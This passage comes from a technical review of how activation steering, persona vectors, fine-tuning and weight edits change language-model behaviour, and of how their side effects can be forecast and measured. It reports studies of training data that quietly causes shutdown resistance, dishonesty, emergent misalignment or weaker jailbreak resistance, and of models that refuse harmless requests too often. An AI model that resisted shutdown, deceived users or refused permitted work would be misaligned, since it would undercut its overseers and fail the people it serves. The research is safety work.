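A small example shows how this allows for asymmetry. Suppose activations have two dimensions, and the directions for A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their cosine similarity is zero, so a forecast based on similarity would show no side effects. Suppose also that W keeps the first number and doubles the second, and that the probes are (1, −0.5) for A and (0.5, 1) for B. Steering A gives Wv = (1, 0), whose dot product with B's probe is 0.5, so B should rise. Steering B gives Wv = (0, 2), whose dot product with A's probe is −1, so A should fall.

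The researchers fitted W and the probes to between 1,288 and 2,039 unsteered responses per model, whereas measuring a full matrix took about 128,000. The forecast also covers behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because a probe only has to detect a behaviour in ordinary text.

### How accurate the forecast was

To test the method, the researchers treated each behaviour in turn as new. They forecast either all the effects of steering it or all the effects of other steered behaviours on it. They then ranked the forecasts and the measured effects from the largest fall to the largest rise, and compared the two rankings. The table gives the range of average rank correlations across the three models.

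| Method | New steered behaviour | New affected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Best refined cosine (whitened) | 0.24–0.27 | 0.21–0.32 |
| Probe alone, without W | 0.25–0.34 | 0.22–0.29 |
| Propagation forecast | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Copying the most similar behaviour already measured | 0.47–0.52 | 0.32–0.52 |
| Limit set by measurement noise | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

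The propagation forecast beat ordinary cosine similarity in all six comparisons, five of them by a statistically significant margin. But its correlations were modest, at 0.27 to 0.39, and it left most of what a forecast could in principle predict unexplained. These correlations cover only the 37 to 46 affected behaviours that the probes could detect reliably. Across all 67, they fell to between 0.16 and 0.30.

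The forecast was better at predicting the direction of changes. In the 10% of cases where it predicted the largest changes, it got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity got 66–75% of the signs right among its own largest predictions, and the researchers couldn't distinguish the small difference between the two methods from zero. The new method has clearer advantages in ranking effects and in covering behaviours that have no steering direction.

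The forecast doesn't give calibrated effect sizes, so it can't be used to predict, for example, that steering will lower refusal by 0.3 points. It is also worse than simple averages at finding the largest side effects. Of the five behaviours with the largest forecast changes, between 25% and 34% were truly among the largest effects. Picking the five behaviours that change most on average, regardless of which behaviour is steered, raised this to between 42% and 54%. The size of a side effect depends more on how easily the affected behaviour changes than on which behaviour is steered. However, calculating those averages requires measuring many other interventions first.

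Most of the error came from the probes. When the researchers steered the model and gave the probes the true change in activations, the rank correlations rose only to 0.27–0.45, and sometimes not at all. When they refitted the probes to measured side effects instead of ordinary text, correlations for new steered behaviours reached 0.65–0.70. The later activations therefore contain much more information about side effects than the original probes extract, but using it requires first running a set of steering experiments, which forecasting is supposed to avoid.

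A simpler use of the same method may be to rank whole interventions by how disruptive they are. The length of the vector Wv had rank correlations of 0.51, 0.79 and 0.65 with the total side effects of each steered behaviour, partly because the researchers used different steering strengths. After they adjusted for strength, the correlations fell to 0.27, 0.60 and 0.56, and the first, for Gemma-3-4B, was no longer clearly above zero.

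### Safety behaviours and strong steering

The forecasts were weaker for safety behaviours, which matter most here. For four core safety behaviours, the average rank correlation was 0.18 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.23 in Qwen. That was better than predicting from each behaviour's average change, but a ranking of only four behaviours is very noisy. For a broader set of ten safety behaviours, the correlations were only 0.11 and 0.07, and the average changes gave better predictions than the forecasts.

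The forecast is also linear, so doubling the steering strength doubles every predicted side effect. This approximation was reasonable within the ranges tested, though the data departed from a straight line more often than chance would explain. It may fail at higher strengths. Mahmoud and colleagues found that attack success jumped suddenly when they steered harder towards truthful answers, which a linear forecast could not have predicted.

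### Persona vectors

The best-known forecasts of side effects from ordinary training use persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025. A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as evil or sycophancy. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how researchers start from a written description of the trait and compute the direction as a difference of means.

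To forecast the effect of a training set, researchers compare its answers with those the untrained model would give:

projection difference = (mean h, training answers − mean h, model's own answers) · v

Here h is an activation and v is the persona vector. If the training answers average 3.0 along the vector for evil and the model's own answers average 1.2, the difference is 1.8, which suggests that training will push the model towards evil. The same calculation on single examples can flag problems that content filters based on language models miss. This is useful because harmless-looking data can have bad effects. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) reports that Chen, Arditi and colleagues found that training on mathematics problems with invalid solutions made models more inclined towards evil.

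*Knowingly Wrong* also describes a strong correlation between how far training moves a model along a persona vector and how strongly the trained model shows the trait. Because that movement is known only after training, the correlation supports using persona vectors to diagnose a trained model, but is weaker evidence that projecting the data beforehand will predict the result. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) tracks seven traits during training, which could let developers stop early. However, the method needs calibrating, and its reliability depends on how similar the new training run is to the calibration runs.

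A forecast based on data also misses the effects of the training method. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses Drake and Eberstadt's experiments on a 32-billion-parameter model. Low-rank adapters trained on insecure code moved the model along the misalignment direction, but training all the weights on the same code did not. The projection difference would be the same for both methods, because the data and the original model were the same, yet the adapters caused more misalignment, especially the smallest ones.

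The form of the training data can also affect whether a model becomes misaligned. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found that fine-tuning on human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on artificial instructions and responses made from the same content did. Someone judging the documents by content alone could easily have overestimated the risk. They also found that misalignment training strengthens features for deception, sarcasm and manipulation.

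### Simulating training with steering

In *From Data to Behavior*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) forecast the effects of training on a dataset by using the data to steer the model before training on it. They average the model's activations over the training examples, add a multiple of that average at every layer, and test how the model behaves.

One experiment used training sets with a hidden bias towards an animal, a place or a politician. Neither keyword searches nor GPT-4o detected the bias. The table shows the percentage of responses in which Qwen3-14B named each one when asked for its favourite.

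| Favourite | Before training | After training | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The forecasts for the panda and the UK were close. The Reagan forecast was in the right direction but missed most of the change, and the New York forecast was in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues took the best result over a range of strengths as the forecast. If "best" means closest to the outcome, a developer could not know which strength to use without first training the model.

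The safety results have a similar weakness. The method correctly forecast that Qwen3-14B would become less safe after training on each of four harmless or code-related datasets. But it forecast the largest drops in safety for the two sets of ordinary instructions, which actually had the smallest effects. A developer using the forecasts to choose the safest of the four sets would have been misled. Forecasting was faster than training, taking about 450 seconds of processor time on Qwen3-14B compared with 1,700 to 2,500.

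Forecasts can be useful without numbers. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoder features to find, before training, concepts that distinguish preferred answers from rejected ones. These concepts give developers a list of behaviours the model might learn. With this approach, the researchers found that Dolci, a widely used open dataset, made models easier to jailbreak.

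### Harder tests for forecasts

Researchers have had few examples on which to test such methods. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, used automated searches to find 6,575 small training sets that look ordinary but cause one of eight unexpected behaviours, such as resisting shutdown or recommending self-harm. They also cite a case from outside experiments, in which a dataset of business skills used to train Claude Opus 4.7 turned out to increase dishonesty in the deployed model.

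Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 of these training sets and tried to name a behaviour that each set caused. They were right 63% of the time, while random guessing would have scored 50% because many of the sets cause several behaviours. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%, partly because it often answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the sets caused. Always giving that answer would have scored about as well as the researchers did. On the stricter test of naming the behaviour that the search had aimed for, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57% and the researchers 21%, compared with 12.5% expected by chance.

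The searches favoured data whose effects were hard to guess, so these scores probably understate how predictable ordinary training is. Ye and colleagues found the datasets using a model with 1.7 billion parameters, but 72% of them caused the same behaviour in all five other models tested, which gives some reason for optimism about forecasting from data. The figure was lower, at 53%, for the most surprising datasets.

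Forecasting becomes easier once a model has been trained and tested on one subject. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on unsafe or sycophantic answers about one subject and tested them on others. The rates followed an approximately straight line:

Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(rate on training subject)

Φ⁻¹ converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. With made-up values of a = −0.5 and b = 0.6, if a model gave unsafe answers to 50% of medical questions, the forecast for DIY questions would be about 31%. If it gave unsafe answers to 84% of medical questions, the forecast for DIY would be 54%.

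Lines fitted to four of the models predicted results for the fifth fairly well, explaining a median of 67% of the variance in unsafe answers and 94% in sycophancy. This method can reduce testing, but it can't forecast side effects before training, because a developer must first train the model and measure its behaviour on the training subject.

Localized training changed the line for unsafe answers. When Mukherjee and colleagues trained only three consecutive layers, the slope b was lower for the last three than for the first three in 48 of 50 comparisons. For models trained on bad medical advice and tested on DIY questions, it was 0.37 for the last layers and 0.63 for the first, so training the last layers spread the bad advice less once the model had learned it well. For sycophancy, the choice of layers made almost no difference, and models became about as sycophantic on new subjects as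 on the one in the training data. A developer can't assume that a line fitted to whole-model training will work for localized training, or that training only late layers will limit the spread of every behaviour.

### Why the figures aren't comparable

The rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 for steering and the strong correlation for persona vectors measure different things, so comparing them does not show that training is easier to predict than steering. Ong and colleagues ranked the effects of each intervention across dozens of behaviours, most of which changed only slightly. The persona-vector correlation compares trained models on one trait at a time, and it uses activations measured after training.

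Forecasts also score higher when the outcomes vary more. When Ong and colleagues forecast which of two side effects would be larger, they were right 48–53% of the time for the quarter of pairs closest in size, no better than guessing, and 70–73% of the time for the quarter furthest apart. If some training sets openly display a trait and others don't, their effects will be far apart and easier to rank. When the data displays the trait, the shift is also partly intended rather than a side effect.

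None of these studies made a fair comparison, which would require steering and fine-tuning the same model towards the same behaviour by the same amount. Researchers would also need to make both forecasts in advance, for the same list of affected behaviours, and score them in the same way.

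## Steering, prompting and fine-tuning compared under one protocol

Each study of side effects usually compares two or three kinds of intervention, using its own models and tests. Chen and colleagues compared pinpoint tuning with whole-model fine-tuning, but not with steering or a well-written prompt. Ostermann and colleagues note that researchers mostly compare steering methods with one another or with prompts, and seldom with fine-tuning or LoRA. Based on separate studies, they rated steering as good at avoiding spillover, and prompting and LoRA as mixed. SteerScope, a benchmark published in October 2026, tested all of these on the same models and questions, and no steering method clearly beat prompting.

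### SteerScope

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 methods on Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Nineteen change activations, and the other four are two kinds of prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning. Each method had to make the model's answers express a given concept. The 500 concepts came from the labels of sparse autoencoder features, and most were not safety behaviours. For each concept, a larger model wrote 72 pairs of answers as training data, with only one answer in each pair expressing the concept.

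SteerScope has 15 metrics. One measures efficacy, with GPT-4o-mini rating from 0 to 2 how clearly an answer expresses the concept. Eleven measure side effects:

- relevance to the user's instruction, and fluency
- language understanding, knowledge, mathematics, and following exact instructions
- truthfulness, and two measures of social bias
- harmful requests answered, and harmless requests refused

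The remaining three measure how well the effect carries over to other languages and how much it depends on the training data.

To combine the eleven side effects, Yang and colleagues put each on the same scale and took the mean:

side effect = (score before − score after) / (highest possible score − lowest possible score)

The sign is reversed for measures where a lower score is better, so a positive number always means harm. A combined score of 0.10 means an average loss of ten percentage points. The average can hide a serious failure. A rise of 44 percentage points in the share of harmful requests answered would give a combined score of only 0.04 if nothing else changed.

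For most steering methods, the researchers tried up to 14 strengths and plotted side effects against efficacy as a curve. They tested prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning at one strength each, so each appears as a single point.

Several steering methods expressed the concepts more strongly than the better kind of prompting, but in both models every method that did so also had a larger combined side effect. A developer who needs a stronger effect than a prompt can give may still choose steering.

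The result doesn't depend much on weighting the eleven measures equally. Yang and colleagues drew a million random sets of weights and checked whether any other method had both higher efficacy and smaller side effects than prompting. When all sets of weights were equally likely, no other method did in at least 99.8% of draws. When most of the weight fell on a few measures, this held in 89% of draws for the smaller model and 92% for the larger. A developer who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore find a better method than prompting.

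One of the strongest steering methods, A-PSR, learns to imitate prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, found that a prompt strongly changes the activations of some tokens and barely affects others, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector to all of them. A-PSR instead sets the strength for each token:

h′ = h + α × max(0, h·w + b) × v

Training finds w, b and v for every layer by matching the activations that a prompt produces. Heyman and Vandeputte tested A-PSR on evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas. At the same level of coherence, it slightly beat prompting in two Llama models and clearly beat it in Qwen2.5-7B, where its average trait score was 83.9, compared with 71.6 for prompting.

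In SteerScope, A-PSR raised the concept rating by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger, with combined side effects of 0.11 and 0.12. The two studies are compatible because the persona tests controlled only for coherence, while SteerScope also counts losses in relevance, knowledge and safety. Heyman and Vandeputte had already found that A-PSR beat prompting on an older benchmark with Gemma-2-2B, but with a noticeable drop in relevance.

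### Side effects per unit of efficacy

Methods that change the intended behaviour by different amounts are hard to compare directly. One rough solution is to divide a side effect by the gain:

cost = loss of instruction relevance / gain in concept rating

Instruction relevance is a rating from 0 to 2 of whether the answer still addresses what the user asked. With prompting, Gemma-2-2B gained 0.957 points for the concept and lost 0.111 points of relevance, so it lost about 0.12 points of relevance per point gained (0.111 / 0.957). The table gives this ratio for five methods, using English prompts. "Mean difference" is ordinary steering along a difference of means.

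| Method | Concept gain, 2B | Relevance loss, 2B | Cost, 2B | Cost, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.957 | 0.111 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| LoRA | 1.078 | 0.304 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| A-PSR | 1.312 | 0.484 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.173 | 0.685 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| Mean difference | 0.314 | 0.265 | 0.84 | 0.83 |

We calculated the ratios ourselves, and they don't appear in the paper. The figures for full fine-tuning cover only 13 concepts in the smaller model and 15 in the larger, compared with 50 for the other methods. The order also changes with the model, since LoRA had milder side effects than A-PSR in the smaller one and worse side effects in the larger one.

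The ratio assumes that side effects grow in proportion to efficacy. Steering often breaks this assumption, because strong settings can do disproportionate damage. A-PSR's ratio might be lower at a weaker setting that matched the efficacy of prompting.

Comparing methods with similar gains avoids that assumption. In the smaller model, LoReFT, which learns small adjustments to the activations in four layers, gained 1.207 points and lost 0.420 points of relevance, while full fine-tuning gained 1.173 and lost 0.685. In the larger model, LoRA gained 0.819 and lost 0.187, while full fine-tuning gained 0.860 and lost 0.527. In both pairs, the more limited intervention lost less relevance for a similar gain. LoRA was also localized here, since it changed only one attention matrix in each of four layers, but the researchers hadn't chosen those layers by looking for the concept.

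Some of the lost relevance may come from the task. The training answers were written under instructions to include the concept "even if the overall meaning is not fully coherent", and fine-tuning teaches a model to copy such answers. The low cost of prompting also depends on the prompt. DeepSeek-V3.2, a much larger model, wrote the better prompts individually for each concept. A cruder prompt, with an instruction to bring in the concept even if the answer made no sense, had a cost of 0.40 in the smaller model, higher than LoRA or A-PSR.

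### Prompts in other languages

Yang and colleagues built their interventions with English data, then tested them on the same questions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. They compared each score with the unsteered model's score in the same language, so the model's weaker performance in some languages doesn't by itself explain the results.

In Gemma-2-2B, the methods mostly remained effective outside English, but the loss of instruction relevance grew for 11 of the 13 methods with a large enough effect to compare. It rose from 0.111 to 0.197 with prompting and from 0.304 to 0.475 with LoRA. With mean-difference steering it rose from 0.265 to 0.606 while the concept gain stayed at 0.31, so testing that method only in English would underestimate its side effect by more than half.

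The other results were less clear. Full fine-tuning was one of the 11 methods whose loss grew, but it grew by only 0.001, and the method's efficacy fell by a quarter. The two methods whose loss shrank also expressed the concept less in the new languages, so they may have done less damage partly because their overall effect was weaker.

### From a steering vector to weight edits

Steering and fine-tuning have more in common than their names suggest. Many of a model's layers contain a step that multiplies an activation h by a matrix W and adds a fixed vector b. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, describe both kinds of intervention with one formula:

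output = (W + ΔW)h + (b + Δb)

Fine-tuning and LoRA change the weights W, so their effect depends on the input, while steering changes the bias b and adds the same vector every time. Xu and colleagues applied local weight changes, LoRA and steering at the same layer and varied their strength. The three methods produced curves with very similar shapes. As strength grew, the model's preference for the intended concept rose and then levelled off, while its ability to give coherent, relevant answers declined. The strength of an intervention may therefore matter as much as its type.

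Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, turn a steering vector into edits of individual attention heads and neurons. They argue that ordinary steering disturbs unrelated functions because it applies the same push whatever each component is doing. Their method needs no training beyond a search for good settings:

1. For each attention block and MLP, compute a steering vector v as a difference of means, using the block's outputs on responses that do and don't show the behaviour.
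2. Score each head or neuron by how closely its average output points along v: g = cos(v, Wμ), where W is the matrix or vector through which it writes to the residual stream and μ is its average input.
3. Convert the score into an edit strength, λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)). The settings ρ and α control how large the edits are and how many components they reach.
4. Add λv̂k̂ᵀ to W, where v̂ is v scaled to length one, and k̂ is Wᵀv scaled to length one.

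The third step leaves weakly related components unchanged. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, a component changes only if the absolute value of its score is above 0.16. A head with a score of 0.10 does not change, one with 0.20 gets a strength of 1, and one with −0.18 gets a strength of −0.5.

The fourth step changes a component's output only along v. The effect is largest on inputs where the output was already strong in that direction. A positive λ amplifies the output along v, and a negative λ damps it. Once edited, the model runs without anything being added to its activations.

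### Steer2Edit against steering

Sun and colleagues measured safety as how often a model refused harmful requests disguised by two automated jailbreak attacks, and utility as its average accuracy on school mathematics, coding and common-sense questions. The table compares Steer2Edit with steering at one strength for each model. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Version | Harmful requests refused | Utility |
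|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Original | 49.9 | 35.5 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Steering of selected units | 87.5 | 16.0 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Steer2Edit | 88.2 | 28.0 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Original | 66.6 | 51.8 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Steering | 79.4 | 37.9 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | Steer2Edit | 97.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Original | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steering | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Steer2Edit | 98.2 | 76.0 |

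The comparison is clearest in the Qwen model, where both methods left the same utility but Steer2Edit produced 13 points more refusals. In the smaller Llama, Steer2Edit produced as many refusals as a method that steers selected attention units, and it preserved far more utility. The trade-off curves mostly agree with these results. Only one steering method came close to Steer2Edit in Mistral-7B, and none did in Llama-2-7B.

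Side effects smaller than those of steering can still be large. Llama-2-7B lost about a fifth of its utility, and the 70-billion-parameter version lost almost a third, with its mathematics score falling from 48.3% to 26.9%. The larger model lost 0.53 points of utility for each extra point of refusals, and the smaller one lost 0.20. Gentle steering of the larger model reduced utility by only 0.18 points per extra point of refusals, but it raised refusals by just eight points.

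Sun and colleagues also measured how often the model refused harmless requests that sound unsafe. Llama-2-7B already refused 60.1% of these, and after Steer2Edit it refused 66.4%. A moderate amount of steering led to about the same rate but raised refusals of jailbreak requests to only 60.5%. Steer2Edit's extra refusals were therefore fairly well targeted, although the model remained far too cautious.

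Steer2Edit improved truthfulness more than all three steering methods at similar utility in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B. In Llama-3-8B, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, while utility fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. But TruthfulQA accuracy is a weak measure of truthfulness. When Sun and colleagues edited all the components in a block instead of a selected few, utility fell to zero and the model could no longer answer ordinary questions, yet its TruthfulQA score rose to 57.95%, higher than with the selective edits.

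The paper concludes that editing only a few components is essential. The safety results support this, since dense edits ruined both models tested. But in Gemma-2-2B, dense edits for truthfulness scored slightly higher than selective ones on both truthfulness and utility. The paper also doesn't test edits to randomly chosen components, so it is unclear how much the results depend on which heads and neurons are edited rather than how many.

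Steer2Edit also had a tuning advantage, which could account for part of its lead. The researchers searched over three settings for it but varied only the strength for each of the three main steering methods.

### Steer2Edit against fine-tuning

Sun and colleagues also ran full fine-tuning and rank-one LoRA on data used to find the steering vectors. For safety, full fine-tuning increased refusals but often made the models refuse harmless requests, and utility fell sharply, especially in Mistral. For truthfulness, it improved results modestly and noticeably reduced utility. Its trade-off curves looked much like those of steering and were worse than those of Steer2Edit. Rank-one LoRA changed little in either case.

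The comparison is unfair to fine-tuning, because its safety training examples were all refusals of harmful requests. Steer2Edit also used helpful answers to harmless questions, since it needs both kinds of example to compute the steering vector. A model trained only on refusals is likely to refuse too much, regardless of which weights the training changes. The NeST experiments instead used equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests.

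The amount of training data may explain why LoRA did badly here and well in SteerScope. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) also found that with small training sets, LoRA improved Llama-3.1-8B's truthfulness less than a steering method did and reduced utility more. In SteerScope, LoRA needed more examples than simpler methods to approach its full effect. In Gemma-2-9B, its gain on a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency was 0.09 with 24 examples per concept, and 0.69 with all 144 on a similar set of prompts. When data is scarce, LoRA may therefore have more side effects relative to its efficacy than SteerScope's table suggests.

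### What decides the size of side effects

In SteerScope, full fine-tuning had larger side effects than more limited training at similar efficacy, which fits Chen and colleagues' results for pinpoint tuning in Llama-2. But changing less of a model doesn't reliably reduce side effects. Mean-difference steering adds one direction at one layer, yet it lost the most relevance per unit of efficacy in the table. Prompting, which changes no component directly, lost the least. Methods that learned interventions from examples of the desired output generally had better trade-offs than methods that took a direction straight from the activations. How researchers construct an intervention may therefore matter more than how many components it changes.

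None of these studies tests whether anyone can predict side effects, the question that *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* addresses. SteerScope's curves and those fitted by Xu and colleagues describe side effects the researchers had already measured. The benchmark also gives some reason to doubt that one side effect is a good predictor of another. When Yang and colleagues ranked methods separately on each measure, the ranking for refusal of harmless requests correlated weakly or negatively with most of the other rankings.

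*How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) comes closest to testing predictions, using seven mostly safety-related behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and willingness to accept correction. Raj set a limit on how much accuracy four models could lose on three benchmarks, chose the most effective steering strength within that limit, and tested it on new questions. The gains in the intended behaviours carried over well, with a rank correlation of 0.945. The limits on accuracy loss held less reliably. With a limit of one percentage point, only 37.5% of the chosen settings both changed the behaviour and stayed within the limit on new questions, compared with 72.7% for a limit of three points.

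This test repeated the measurements on the same behaviours and three benchmarks, so it does not predict effects on other behaviours. Steering settings that passed could still harm abilities the benchmarks don't cover. Raj did not compare steering with prompting or fine-tuning.

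## How to measure side effects

None of the studies described so far shows both whether localized interventions have smaller side effects than whole-model fine-tuning and whether those side effects are easier to predict. A single experiment could answer both questions if researchers made the interventions equally effective and recorded their predictions of the side effects beforehand.

### What to compare

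Pinpoint tuning changes fewer components than training the whole model and selects which ones to change, while LoRA restricts the form of the changes. Researchers could separate these effects by training the identified components, an equal number of random components, and the whole model, each with and without LoRA. If training the identified components does as much damage as training random ones, selecting them has not reduced the side effects. If both do less damage than training the whole model, the benefit comes from changing fewer weights.

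Chen and colleagues tried five of these six combinations on Llama-2-13B but tested school mathematics in only four, and neither missing result can be worked out from the others. The random components should come from the same layers as the identified ones, because the choice of layer can change the side effects, as it did when researchers edited facts.

One random set isn't enough. If k of B random sets do at least as well as the identified components, the chance of such a result when localization is useless is

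p = (k + 1) / (B + 1)

With five random sets, the number Chen and colleagues trained, p can't fall below 1/6, or 17%. Reaching 5% takes at least 19 sets.

Steering experiments need random directions as controls, and the method used to generate them can affect the result. *SteerCheck* (Luo, Liang and Xuan, 2026) compared a direction against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B with 960 alternatives, all adjusted to cause the same KL divergence on neutral prompts. Completely random directions had, on average, 26.5% of the real direction's effect. Other controls were made by randomly swapping the positive and negative examples in each pair. A quarter of these had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real direction, and the four that had a larger effect than it were all above 0.80. Controls this similar to the real direction can make a genuine effect look as if it isn't specific to that direction, so the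 paper recommends reporting the similarity.

### Checking the components before changing them

A method for finding components can also fit noise. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, propose a validation protocol that would catch this before anyone intervenes. They looked for a direction that separates the moments before a model abandons a correct answer from the moments before it keeps one. They scored each direction by how often it ranked a randomly chosen case of abandoning the answer above a randomly chosen case of keeping it, so guessing would score 0.5.

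In a pilot with Qwen2.5-1.5B, a difference of means scored 0.81 on the examples used to compute it. The protocol then applied four checks:

- Test on questions left out when computing the direction. The pilot score fell to 0.53, and with more data the best scores were 0.58 in Qwen and 0.55 in Llama-3.2-1B.
- Shuffle the labels and repeat the whole procedure, to see what score meaningless labels produce. Qwen's result was barely above the resulting threshold, and Llama's was below it.
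- Look for something known to be there. The same procedure detected whether a prompt contained a challenge with a perfect score of 1.0.
- Set the pass mark in advance. It was 0.70, so both directions failed, and Aamir and Bin Adil did not go on to intervene.

Detecting a challenge in the prompt is very easy, so the third check shows only that the procedure can find a strong signal, and it might miss a weak one. The failure also applies only to two small models and one position in the text. Attention heads could still carry a usable signal, and the same checks would work for a ranking of heads.

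### Strength, seeds and models

Comparing two methods at one setting each can give the wrong answer. Suppose that, at three strengths, method A improves the intended behaviour by 20, 40 and 60 points and lowers the mathematics score by 1, 2 and 6. Method B improves the behaviour by 30, 50 and 70 points and lowers the mathematics score by 2, 3 and 5. At an improvement of 30 points, A does less damage (about 1.5 points, against 2 for B), but at 50 points B does less (3 points, against about 4 for A). Researchers should therefore measure each method at several strengths and compare the side effects at equal improvement. If the method involves training, they can get different strengths by varying the learning rate or saving copies of the model during training.

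Weak settings can also improve behaviours other than the one being targeted. Yang and colleagues found this with some steering methods in SteerScope. Reversing the steering direction removed or reversed the gains, so they didn't come from just any small disturbance to the model.

A developer who wants to deploy a model has to settle on one strength. Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, choose it once on separate data and keep it fixed through three tests, or gates. Steering must change the intended behaviour reliably, preserve general ability, and keep working when the prompt changes, for example when it includes a role to play or encoded text. The third gate uses the worst result instead of the average:

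retention = P(intended answer, changed prompt) / P(intended answer, normal prompt)

Eight combinations of model and method for steering refusal all failed the first gate, and only one passed the third. It passed in Gemma-7B, where the probability of the intended answer fell from 0.58 to 0.48, a retention of 83%. With the same method in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the probability fell from 0.77 to 0.51, a retention of 66%, which failed. Both models ended near 0.5, and Gemma passed because it started lower, so the ratio alone makes its pass look more impressive than it is. Reporting the probabilities alongside the ratio would avoid this problem.

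Every comparison also needs several random seeds, which determine things like the order of the training data. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026), drawing a different sample of the data used to compress a model reversed the ranking of two compression methods in five of eight comparisons. Testing several model families is just as important. Aamir and Bin Adil found that "Are you sure?" made Qwen abandon correct answers more often than an emotional appeal did, but the emotional appeal had the larger effect on Llama.

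### Which behaviours to test

General ability needs testing, but it is the least informative category for safety. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) recommends also testing behaviours closely related to the one being changed, first under ordinary conditions and then under harder ones. Goyal and Daumé steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models kept their general ability and largely continued to refuse plainly harmful requests. Only the tests under harder conditions showed that the models had become substantially easier to jailbreak, even when the steering method was explicitly designed to preserve refusal.

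For an intervention against sycophancy, one related behaviour to measure is accepting valid corrections. Luo and colleagues tested this with pairs of prompts, with the user wrong in one and right in the other. In all four combinations of model and scoring method, steering improved the score when the user was wrong. In three of them, it also lowered the score when the user was right, so the model had probably become more inclined to disagree whether or not the user was right.

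The list should also include refusal of both harmful and harmless requests, honesty, bias, and dispositions such as confidence and optimism. Fafuła's share predictions are evidence that these dispositions can shift even when no refusal is involved. Questions without a correct answer are best for detecting such shifts. Researchers should also test the intended behaviour on topics missing from the training data, since O'Brien and colleagues' models became less sycophantic about philosophy but more sycophantic about politics.

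### What KL divergence can reveal

Measuring KL divergence on ordinary text takes little compute and needs no judge. A large value is a good warning that something has changed, but it doesn't show what. In Luo and colleagues' experiment, two changes with the same KL divergence had opposite effects: the direction against sycophancy moved the model's score by +4.2, and the exact opposite direction moved it by −3.9.

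A low value is reassuring only about the prompts tested. On those prompts, a standard result called Pinsker's inequality limits how much the rate of any behaviour can change:

largest change in rate = √(KL / 2)

The KL divergence here covers whole answers, not just the first word. A divergence of 0.1 allows an answer's probability to change by up to 22 percentage points, and guaranteeing a change of less than one point requires a divergence below 0.0002. These limits apply only to the prompts used to measure the divergence.

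KL divergence can also hide a rare failure on the very prompts that cause it. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, split it into three parts:

KL = change in failure rate + P × (change within failures) + (1 − P) × (change within other answers)

P is the new failure rate. If failures rise from 0.1% to 1% of answers, the first part is only about 0.014. A model that only reworded its harmless answers could easily have a higher total.

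Collateral damage is a related measure that uses activations instead of output probabilities. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, define it as

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where h is the original activation, x is the steered one, both have length one, and Σ is the average of hhᵀ over ordinary text. Σ makes a change count for more in directions that ordinary activations use heavily. If it gives one direction a weight of 0.9 and another a weight of 0.1, a shift of 0.2 costs 0.036 along the first and 0.004 along the second. Their steering method, COAST, searches for the activation that reaches a required similarity to the target direction with the least damage.

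In Qwen2.5-14B, the correlation between damage and accuracy was below −0.9 on each of six benchmarks. Steering strength may explain much of this correlation, because the comparison covered only two methods at many strengths, and stronger steering both moves activations further and lowers scores. Compared with a simpler method that rotates the activation towards the target, COAST raised average accuracy by about 0.3 points in two models and lowered it slightly in two others, on tests of only 100 questions each. The tests involved steering that weakens refusal, so they don't show how COAST would affect a safety improvement.

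The measure is still useful for discarding bad settings before running more demanding tests. Σ can come from text in a particular domain, so a researcher could also compute it from requests the model should refuse.

### False alarms and missed effects

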